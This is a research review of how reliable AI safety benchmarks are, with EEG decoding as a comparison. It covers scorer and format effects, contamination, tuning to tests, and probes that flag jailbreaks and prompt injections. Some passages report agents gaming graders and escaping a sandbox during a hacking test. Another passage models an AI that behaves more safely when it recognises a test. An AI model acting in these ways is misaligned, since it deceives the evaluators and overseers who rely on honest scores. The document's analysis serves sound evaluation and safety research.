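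The scorer's effect also depends on the prompts. Unsafe rates varied more between scorers on HarmEval's prompts (0.197) than on StrongREJECT's (0.107). HarmEval used a toxicity classifier to pick prompts that sounded toxic, while StrongREJECT picked prompts with specific, checkable answers. Scorers can agree more easily on whether a model has explained how to do something specific than on whether its reply to a nasty but vague question is harmful.

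These figures describe the level of the scores, not the order of the models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each of the remaining 20 combinations of prompts and scorer. The safest and least safe models hardly changed rank. For example, two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the finance model WiroAI-Finance ranged over nine places, and a medical model and another finance model ranged over six each.

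This shows that the combination of prompts and scorer matters for middle-ranked models, but not which of the two matters more. The same 20 rankings could be used to find out. If rankings agree more when they share a scorer than when they share prompts, scoring is the bigger cause of reversals. The published results don't include this comparison.

### Agreement on fraud, disagreement on privacy

Averages over a whole benchmark can also hide disagreement about particular harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used Campbell and Fiske's approach, treating each category of harm as a trait and each benchmark as a method. For each category, they compared the average Spearman correlation between its rankings on different benchmarks with the average correlation between its rankings and those for other categories on the same benchmark.

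| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Economic harm | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
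| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A buyer looking for the model least likely to help with fraud would get a similar answer from any of these benchmarks, but for privacy the answer depends heavily on which benchmark they use.

However, a model's rank on fraud agrees almost as well with its rank on other harms in the same benchmark (0.81) as with its rank on fraud in other benchmarks (0.84), so the fraud results don't show that the benchmarks measure anything specific to fraud. The shared factor is probably a general willingness to comply, similar to the refusal strictness that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The abliterated models also make high correlations easier to get, since almost any test will rank them as less safe than a cautious model.

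Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found that many were borderline. One type is a question about how surveillance cameras could reveal private information. Some scorers mark down any substantive explanation, while others mark down only usable instructions. Another is about how someone might react if a company collected their travel history without consent, and scorers differ on whether discussing it counts as unsafe.

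Such cases could explain the low agreement on privacy, but so could differences between the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name, and "privacy" may cover different requests in different benchmarks. They also treated each scorer as a single combination of judge model, instructions, examples and threshold, so their results can't show which part matters most.

### How a scorer can change the order

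A poor scorer doesn't necessarily produce a poor ranking. Suppose a scorer flags a share T of the truly harmful answers and a share F of the harmless ones. If a model's true harmful rate is h, then on average

measured rate = F + (T − F)h.

If T is larger than F and both are the same for every model, a higher true rate always gives a higher measured rate. The ranking is then correct apart from chance, even if the scores are badly wrong.

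The ranking can change when the scorer makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts and model B to 25%. If the scorer flags 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, their measured rates are 26% and 30%. But if A explains its refusals at length and the scorer mistakes more of these explanations for help, it might wrongly flag 20% of A's harmless answers. A's measured rate would then rise to 34%, making it look less safe than B.

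There is some evidence that judges make uneven mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip in adversarial tests. One reason it gives is that a judge validated on one model's answers often has to score answers written in a different style. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models.

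Large disagreements between judges may not change a ranking if the judges differ only in severity. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in judges' severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

### The same questions with and without answer options

Question format can matter too. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, but their benchmarks also differed in content. Gringras kept the content the same by asking 220 multiple-choice questions both with and without their answer options. Five models answered both versions in two setups, and the choice of setup made little difference to the overall scores. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

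| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Apart from the test of facts about AI, the scores moved by about 5 to 20 points. But the scorer changed along with the format, since a program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. If the judge had been equally lenient on every test, the MMLU score would have risen too, but it fell. However, the judge had separate instructions for each test, so it could still have been too lenient on some of them.

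On BBQ, open questions removed most of the differences between models. Scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice and from 97.5% to 100% in the open version. Each model gave 120 answers, so two models at 99.2% were each one answer short of a perfect score. Differences this small are barely enough to rank the models.

The sycophancy results are a better test of whether format changes how models rank. The next table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The two right-hand columns come from Gringras's main study, which used about 500 multiple-choice questions per model. In the last column, the model worked inside a program that split each question into parts.

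| Model | 70 questions, multiple choice | Same 70, open-ended | About 500, multiple choice | About 500, question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

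On the 70 questions, GPT-5.2 leads in multiple choice and Opus leads when the answer options are removed. Gringras gives this as an example of format reordering models. The example isn't very strong, because Opus also leads in multiple choice on the larger set of questions. GPT-5.2's lead may therefore come from the choice of those 70. Format does seem to affect the two models differently, since removing the options raised Opus's score by 33 points and GPT-5.2's by only 3. Even so, the rankings of the five models in the two formats have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, so format had a large effect on the scores but a smaller one on the order.

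How a scorer extracts the letter from an answer can also favour particular models. Llama 4 often reasons at length before giving its final answer. Taking the last answer in its response instead of the first raised its accuracy in one BBQ test from 76.7% to 93.0%, but made little difference to the other models.

In a side test of commercial agent software, the program that extracted answers read the "I" in replies like "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. This widened the gap between two products to 48 points, which fell to 15 when Gringras fixed the bug. According to Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, American, British and Singaporean government testers also got different results when they ran the same maths test on the same model. They traced the differences to token limits and to how their software read the answers.

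### What scaffolding changes

The main study, which Gringras registered in advance, asked whether safety scores survive scaffolding, the software wrapped around a model to turn it into an agent or part of a larger system. It collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy test, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench that covers refusal and over-refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

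- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent** has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first copy may then revise.
- **Map-reduce** splits the question into sub-questions, has separate calls to the model answer them, and combines the results.

The average share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Much of the drop under map-reduce may come from question format. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, the model calls that worked on the parts rarely saw the answer options. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the answer options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

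Gringras then calculated how much of the variation in the answers each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model and benchmark together (interaction) | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold and benchmark together (interaction) | 1.5% |
| Model and scaffold together (interaction) | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |

The 15.1% mostly reflects differences in difficulty between tests. Models gave safe answers to 91% of the BBQ questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions, and a difference like that can leave the order of the models unchanged. The 15.1% therefore doesn't show that the choice of benchmark matters about 30 times as much as scaffolding for ranking models.

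Rankings depend on the variation that involves the model. Consistent differences between models explain 1.5% of the total variation, slightly less than the 1.9% that comes from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Models doing unusually well or badly with particular scaffolds account for 0.5%. Benchmark choice therefore affects the order about four times as much as scaffolding does. Most of the remaining variation is between individual answers, and much of that averages out over hundreds of questions.

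A change with a small average effect can still reorder the models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the overall rate by less than half a point, but Opus fell by 17 points, from first place to third, and Llama 4 rose by 19. Scores can also fall while the ranking stays nearly the same. When Gringras told six models to check their answers aggressively for bias, accuracy on 300 BBQ questions fell by between 2 and 22 points in all six, but the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.94.

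### Why a reliability of 0.251 settles little

Generalisability theory is a way to estimate whether a ranking would survive a change in the test conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains its main measure, the generalisability coefficient, G. It has the same form as the reliability of an average described earlier, and it counts only variation that changes the order as error:

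G = σ²(models) / (σ²(models) + σ²(error)).

Here σ²(models) is the variance of the models' true averages over all the conditions that the tester would accept. In Gringras's study, the conditions are benchmarks and scaffolds, so the error is

σ²(error) = σ²(model × benchmark)/4 + σ²(model × scaffold)/4 + σ²(model × benchmark × scaffold)/16.

The divisors are 4 and 16 because each model's average covers four benchmarks, four scaffolds (ways of running the model), and 16 combinations of the two. A G of 1 would mean new benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind should rank the models in the same order, and a G of 0 would mean the average would be no guide to which models are safer in general.

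The estimated G of 0.251 is low. It implies that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in the four-benchmark average. Most of the error comes from the interaction between models and benchmarks. Gringras estimates that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise G to 0.51.

The 95% interval (0 to 0.879) is too wide to tell whether the average is useless or very good, mainly because the calculation includes only five models (the data for Gemini 3 Pro were incomplete). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that this kind of study may use tens of thousands of scores to estimate the error, but how precisely it can estimate the variance between models depends on the number of models minus one. Even with five models measured perfectly, the variance among all similar models could plausibly be anywhere from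 a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, and asking the same five models more questions wouldn't narrow that range.

The estimate also depends on decisions about the data. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.37 with a different method that includes all six models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reported 0.000 and concluded that no overall safety score from these data had any reliability. Gringras later excluded 2,696 records, most of them sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini, and the estimate rose to 0.251. The BBQ format gap also shrank between versions of the paper, from 16.2 points to 4.8, because the multiple-choice score changed while the open-ended score stayed at 99.2%.

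### Brain decoding under different protocols

EEG researchers face similar choices before decoding, such as which electrode to use as a reference, which frequencies to keep and whether to throw out noisy trials. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined seven such choices, each with two common options, and ran all 128 combinations on six datasets. They trained a small neural network on data prepared in one way and tested it on all 128 versions.

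On the recordings listed in MOABB as BNCI 2014-001, preparing the data differently changed an average of 42% of the predictions. Accuracy ranged from 25.7%, about chance level for four kinds of imagery, to 49.7%. On Physionet, 22% of predictions changed, and on two P300 datasets only 3% to 4% did. Predictions change easily when a network is close to guessing, and this network's accuracy averaged 38% on BNCI 2014-001, compared with more than 83% on the P300 data.

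The experiment is harsher than normal practice, because labs usually train and test on data prepared in the same way. But the mismatch isn't the whole explanation, since the share of changed predictions on BNCI 2014-001 was still 42% when Hou and colleagues trained on all 128 versions at once. Their results provide little evidence about rankings, because they tested only two networks and don't compare the two under each preparation. They do cite earlier work by Kessler and colleagues, who found that preparation choices can reverse model rankings.

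The rule for splitting data into training and test sets can also change a ranking. In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) compared four classifiers on three datasets with 74 participants. The classifiers had to detect how hard participants' memory was working while the participants watched a stream of letters or numbers and compared each with an earlier one.

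In these experiments, each level of difficulty lasted for a block of 40 seconds or more. If software shuffles two-second pieces of the recording before dividing them into training and test data, both sets will contain pieces from the same block. A classifier can then recognise the block, perhaps from signs of drowsiness or a shifted electrode, without detecting mental effort. The strictest scheme avoids this by training on the earliest blocks and testing on later ones.

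| Classifier | Train on early blocks, test on later ones | Shuffle, then split |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-bank CSP | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Riemannian distance, separate frequency bands | 65.7% | 74.6% |
| Power in frequency bands | 62.5% | 73.3% |
| Riemannian distance, one broad band | 59.4% | 66.0% |

Shuffling raised the average accuracy of filter-bank CSP by 19 points. (The abstract's "up to 30.4%" is the top of the 95% interval for this difference, which starts at 17.5.) The order of the averages is the same in both columns, but filter-bank CSP's lead over the next classifier grows from 0.2 points to more than 10. The order did change when the two levels of difficulty were close together. On the same data, the Riemannian classifier with separate bands was significantly better than filter-bank CSP under the strict scheme and significantly worse after shuffling, so the change in testing alone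 reversed the result.

This problem is probably much smaller in the MOABB studies. Motor-imagery experiments usually mix left-hand and right-hand trials a few seconds apart, so slow changes affect both kinds about equally. But both experiments show that two labs could disagree about the best decoder even with the same recordings.

### Separating the data from the protocol

People often call a method or model "dataset-dependent" when its rank changes between datasets, which is fair if everything else stays the same. Jayaram and Barachant used the same scoring rule and data-splitting method for all twelve datasets, so a change in scoring can't explain why filter-bank CSP won on some and lost on others.

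A reversal between two safety benchmarks is much harder to interpret. Suppose model A looks safer on HarmEval and model B looks safer on JailbreakBench. A may handle HarmEval's prompts better, or HarmEval's scorer may favor A's style of answering. The published scores cover only two of the four possible combinations of prompts and scorer. The other two require scoring the answers from each benchmark with the other benchmark's scorer. If A still looks safer on HarmEval's prompts and B still looks safer on JailbreakBench's, the prompts caused the reversal. If both results flip, the scorers caused it.

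Testing all combinations of scorers and prompts takes fairly little work, because each model has to answer each prompt only once. Testing the effect of question format takes more work, because researchers have to rewrite the questions and run the models again. They would also have to keep the scorer the same, for instance by having one language model judge both multiple-choice and open-ended answers.

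Current evidence indicates that scoring and question format strongly affect how dangerous a model looks. They probably also cause some of the rank reversals between safety benchmarks, especially among mid-ranked models, but nobody has measured how many.

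## Whether models are tuned to a few familiar safety tests

A safety test can become less useful once it is widely known, even if its scoring is sound. Many papers may rely on the same few tests (concentration). Test items may end up in a model's training data (contamination). Developers may train a model, or choose between versions of it, to do well on a test they know (tuning). Concentration makes contamination and tuning more likely but isn't evidence that either has happened.

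Proof that models were tuned to a test wouldn't show that their ranking is wrong. The order is most likely to change on a fresh test of the same property if some developers tune much more than others. The heavily tuned models would do well on the familiar test and noticeably worse on the fresh one.

### The brain-decoding precedent

In 2018, Jayaram and Barachant counted more than a thousand journal and conference submissions from the previous year and a half that used data from BCI Competitions III and IV. These data cover fewer than 50 subjects in total. The data had been public for over a decade, so the full number of papers was probably much higher. Jayaram and Barachant thought overfitting to these recordings was likely.

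This can happen even if every researcher is careful. Suppose a thousand methods are equally good, and chance shifts each one's average accuracy with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If these errors are independent, the top-scoring method will seem about 3.2 points better than it is, and it will also be the most likely to become well known. Its advantage would disappear on new subjects. The real effect is probably smaller, because chance affects methods tested on the same people in similar ways.

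The count of papers is good evidence that research concentrates on a few tests, but not that models are overfitted to them. Filter-bank CSP won on its original competition datasets and lost on Physionet, which could reflect overfitting or a real difference between the recordings. Heavy use of a test doesn't always distort its rankings. After years of competition on ImageNet, image classifiers kept almost the same order on new photos. But ImageNet's test set had tens of thousands of photos, so luck was much less likely to affect its rankings than those from a brain-computer interface dataset with fewer than 50 people.

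### Many published tests, few in common use

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018. Only seven are in its "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited tests, but the other 188 are sorted by complexity, so some of them may also be widely used. The paper that introduced AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations, but many may be for the well-known jailbreak method it also introduced.

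Solanke lists 137 of the benchmarks' code repositories as stale. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed test only known risks, mostly with predetermined triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new ways to trigger a known risk. Developers can easily tune a model to fixed prompts that nobody updates.

Companies mostly highlight different benchmarks from one another when they announce models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found 231 benchmarks of all kinds highlighted in 139 model releases by 11 companies in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were each used by only one company, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The three benchmarks they name as widely used test science, programming and maths.

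Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* looked at seven leading models and checked which of nine capability tests and nine "responsible AI" tests their developers had reported results for. The responsible-AI tests include BBQ, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, as well as tests of factual accuracy and hacking skill.

| Model | Capability tests reported | Responsible-AI tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
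| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only 5 of 63 for responsible AI. Stanford HAI notes that the developers do test safety internally but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare.

Published safety tests may influence developers less than their citations suggest. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, rather than on published benchmarks. One participant didn't know whether anyone had adopted their benchmark.

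If this is typical, companies have little reason to tune to public safety tests. But five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the whole industry. The interviewees also named "hill-climbing", or raising a score step by step, as one of the intended uses of a safety benchmark. Hill-climbing is hard to distinguish from tuning unless someone also checks the model on a new test.

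### What leaked test items do to a score

The best evidence of contamination comes from capability tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of maths benchmarks that found strong signs of leakage in about half of 31 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which contamination inflated scores more when there was more of it and when the model was larger.

The effect of leaked safety prompts is harder to predict. A leaked maths problem may come with an answer to memorise, but the right response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which most models can already give. Web pages that quote AdvBench prompts may pair them with refusals or with successful jailbreaks, so a leak could raise or lower a safety score. But if a developer deliberately trains a model to refuse those prompts, its score will almost certainly improve.

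Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination:

- **Direct:** the test items are in the training data, word for word or rephrased.
- **Derivative:** the training data contain the documents from which someone wrote the items.
- **Temporal:** the training data reveal how an event turned out, when the test asks the model to predict it.
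- **Distributional:** the items are new, but they follow a pattern that is very common in the training data.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answers while taking the test.

Keeping a test set private prevents direct contamination, where a model trains on the test questions themselves, but not distributional contamination, where it trains on similar ones. Distributional contamination is probably the bigger worry for tests of refusal. A model trained to refuse thousands of blunt requests for bombs and poisons may also refuse new requests in that style, including those on a hidden test, but still help when someone asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words.

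Searching training data for exact copies doesn't rule out direct contamination either. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting their contamination status as "unknown". None of the 41 developer releases and evaluation papers they audited addressed all five types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the audit's more detailed figures are less reliable.

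Agents can also get answers during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found several cases. It also found agents gaming the grader, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key through that breach, but they worked out the answers another way during the same runs.

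Those cases involved capability tests. Refusal tests often have no secret answer to find, but an agent with web access could find the benchmark's page and learn that its task is a test.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can tune to a test without training on it. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on the site and published the top scorer.

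The same practice would distort a safety ranking. Suppose a company has 27 equally safe versions of a model, each of which gives harmful answers to 5% of requests like those on a 400-prompt test. If their results are independent, the best-scoring version will have a measured rate of about 3% by luck. It would then rank ahead of a rival that has a true rate of 4% and was tested once, with a typical result. The actual gain would be smaller because versions of one model get correlated results on the same prompts. Trask and colleagues don't give an example of this practice with a safety test.

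The industry consortium MLCommons expected developers to be tempted to tune their models to its safety benchmark, AILuminate. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) says that developers may not tune a model to refuse questions selectively on the benchmark's hazard topics, and that breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons also keeps the details of its scorer secret, because a company could otherwise use the scorer to block any answer that would lose marks. These rules are a sensible precaution, but they don't show that anyone has broken them.

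### Public prompts against hidden ones

The most direct check for tuning is to test a model on two sets of prompts that differ only in whether developers could have seen them. AILuminate is well suited to this because it has a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting.

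The sets are large enough to show even small gaps. If a model's true rate of unacceptable answers is 5% on both sets, the measured rates will rarely differ by more than about half a percentage point by chance. When the 1,200 public prompts are compared with the official set, that margin is about 1.3 points. Both margins are calculated as if the prompts were independent, though some are variants of the same original. A model that did much better on the practice set than on the official set would probably have been tuned to the practice set.

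Finding no gap would be less informative, because the same three suppliers wrote most of the prompts for both sets. Training on the practice set could teach a model their style and improve its score on the official set too. Detecting that kind of tuning would require prompts from other writers. Ghosh and colleagues left the scores out of their paper because the scores might be updated, so the paper doesn't compare the two sets.

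Guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts for harmful content, can be much less accurate on new prompts than on those from public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, about the margin of error for 145 prompts.

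A drop of 57 points is too large to be chance. The paper suggests overfitting or an overlap with the training data, though overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. A guard that had learned nothing general should do about as well as guessing, which the paper puts at 50%. Qwen3Guard scored well below that, which suggests that the new prompts were also different in kind, perhaps because they disguised harmful requests better. Qwen3Guard almost certainly fell behind Granite on the new prompts, so the result still matters for rankings, but it doesn't show whether chat models have the same problem.

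Deniz and colleagues found fairly good agreement between older refusal tests and newly generated prompts, which is the closest thing to a null result for chat models. If a few developers had tuned heavily to the older tests, their models should have dropped in the new ranking, lowering the agreement. This is reassuring about the order of the models, but it doesn't rule out inflated scores for all of them.

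In capability tests, models have sometimes scored far lower on new items than on old ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it could arise if the recent problems were much harder.

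Rewording old prompts is another possible check, but most experiments that do this also make the prompts better at breaking a model's defences. Stanford HAI reports that safety fell in every model tested when AILuminate's testers used jailbreaks. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, software that repeatedly adjusted its prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. These results show that models are easier to misuse than they appear when tested with ordinary prompts, but they don't show that the models were tuned to the original wording, because a jailbreak can also work on a model that has never seen the test.

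A cleaner experiment would change the wording but keep the request equally clear and harmful. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the types of change before scoring and reporting results for both the original and changed versions, with their uncertainty. For a refusal test, researchers would also have to check that the scorer judges answers to both versions by the same standard.

### Keeping hidden prompts hidden

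A secret prompt may not stay secret after evaluators use it to test a closed model. They normally send it to the developer's servers, where the developer could log it and later train on it, even by accident. Contracts can forbid this, but the evaluators still have to trust the developer to comply.

In 2026, Google and several partners tested a way to avoid this problem. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has seen the prompts to a student who has peeked at an exam. In the pilot, Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory. The evaluators loaded reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. This setup was meant to prevent Google from reading the prompts and the evaluators from copying the model.

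The protection was incomplete because, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. They published no scores, so the pilot shows that such a test is feasible but not whether the model does worse on unseen prompts. Running the same model on the practice set and publishing both results would help answer that.

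Secrecy also creates problems, because outsiders can't check hidden prompts for mistakes, and a company that runs a private benchmark may favour its paying clients. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test items private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works, as the makers of the American SAT exam do.

### When a model recognises the test

BCI researchers record the EEG before running any pipeline on it. Participants know they are in an experiment and may concentrate harder than they would at home, but every pipeline decodes the same recording, and none can perform better because it is being tested.

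If something about a prompt suggests a safety test, a language model might refuse a request that it would accept from an ordinary user. Angulo and colleagues leave this "evaluation awareness" out of their five types of contamination, because the model learns nothing about the answers, but they agree that it threatens the validity of scores. New or secret prompts don't solve the problem, since a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its items. AILuminate's prompts, for example, come from contractors and not from real conversations, which could make them recognisable.

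The effect on a ranking depends on how often each model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. If a model recognises a share r of the prompts as a test,

measured harmful rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 2% of requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of a benchmark's prompts as tests. Its harmful-answer rate on the benchmark is 3.6%. Model B's rate is 5% either way. A ranks as safer on the benchmark, but if ordinary requests don't look like tests, A will give harmful answers twice as often as B in ordinary use.

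The comparisons of safety rankings described so far don't measure r, so they can't show whether this has reversed any rankings. Researchers could estimate the effect by putting the same requests in obviously artificial tests and realistic conversations, then checking whether the models' ranking changes. Companies could also compare benchmark scores with how often their models give harmful answers in user logs, but outside evaluators rarely have access to those logs.

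## Whether safety methods proved on one test set work on others

When Jayaram and Barachant refitted Tikhonov-regularised CSP on twelve datasets, its published advantage over plain CSP disappeared. AI developers also need their safety methods to work beyond the data they were first tested on. These methods flag harmful prompts, detect lies, or train a model to behave better.

Most tests of these safety methods are harder than the BCI comparison because they mainly measure how well a model trained on one dataset works on another, without refitting the method to the new data.

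### Filters for harmful prompts

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information.

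With ordinary cross-validation, a simple linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.996. Fomin then merged two very similar datasets and ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, which trains the probe on 16 datasets and tests it on the 17th, leaving out each dataset in turn. The AUC fell to 0.912. On three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

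Six datasets have official test sets, which show what happens with and without training prompts from the same source:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
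| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

One likely reason for the drop is that a probe can learn where a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source is enough to classify a prompt from those datasets correctly. For example, the Enron dataset contains only harmless emails, so a probe can do well on it by treating anything laid out like an email as safe, but it would then miss a malicious instruction planted in an email.

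This shortcut is easy to learn. Using the same activations, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. The shortcut also gives high accuracy. A classifier that knew only each prompt's source, and always gave that source's more common label, would be right on about 90% of the 105,000 prompts.

Recognizing a prompt's source can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so knowing the source doesn't help classify them, yet accuracy dropped by 25 points. The probe had probably learned signs of malice specific to that dataset. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none changed accuracy on left-out datasets by more than two points.

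The method itself appears sound, because in the same table the probe was at least 94% accurate on five of the six datasets when its training prompts came from the same source. A company that can label some of its own users' prompts could therefore refit the probe on them and expect much better results than those in the last column.

The ranking of different kinds of probe is less predictable. Fomin compared the linear probe with a small neural network and with a linear probe on "sparse features", a longer list of numbers, each meant to correspond to a single concept. The first linear probe had the best AUC over all the left-out prompts, 0.912 against 0.84 for each of the others. But it was the outright best on only three of the 17 datasets, while the neural network won six and the sparse-feature probe four. Kendall's W for the three probes, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.10,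 compared with an average of 0.06 for 17 unrelated rankings. The first linear probe probably leads overall because it avoids the worst failures. Its accuracy never fell below 42%, while the sparse-feature probe's dropped to 26% on one dataset.

Some of these reversals come from differences in the probes' thresholds for classifying a prompt as malicious. On an entirely malicious dataset, the probe that flags the most prompts has the highest accuracy, even if it would also flag many harmless ones.

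The ranking also changed when Fomin refitted the probes to another language model. The ordinary linear probe beat the sparse-feature probe by 82% to 75% on Llama, but lost by 68% to 76% on Gemma 3 27B. The linear probe's advantage did not transfer, although the change was of AI model and not of dataset, and the sparse features for the two models came from different sources.

Ready-made filters change places even more. Fomin compared two of Meta's filters and a Llama model acting as judge with the linear probe, which was again tested only on left-out datasets:

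| Share flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama as judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Injections hidden in data | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Extraction attempts | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard is the best at catching plain harmful requests and the worst at catching jailbreaks. That is less surprising than the reversals between probes, because its makers trained it for harmful conversations. The judge's column also depends heavily on its instructions. With four different wordings, its detection rate for hidden injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the wording that caught the most also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. (Fomin works for a security company and designed the probe, so the comparison is not a neutral one.)

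The guard model Qwen3Guard fell behind its rival Granite on newly written prompts, so this is also a case where a trained model transferred poorly and the ranking changed. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, public benchmark prompts are openly harmful and easy to match to a pattern.

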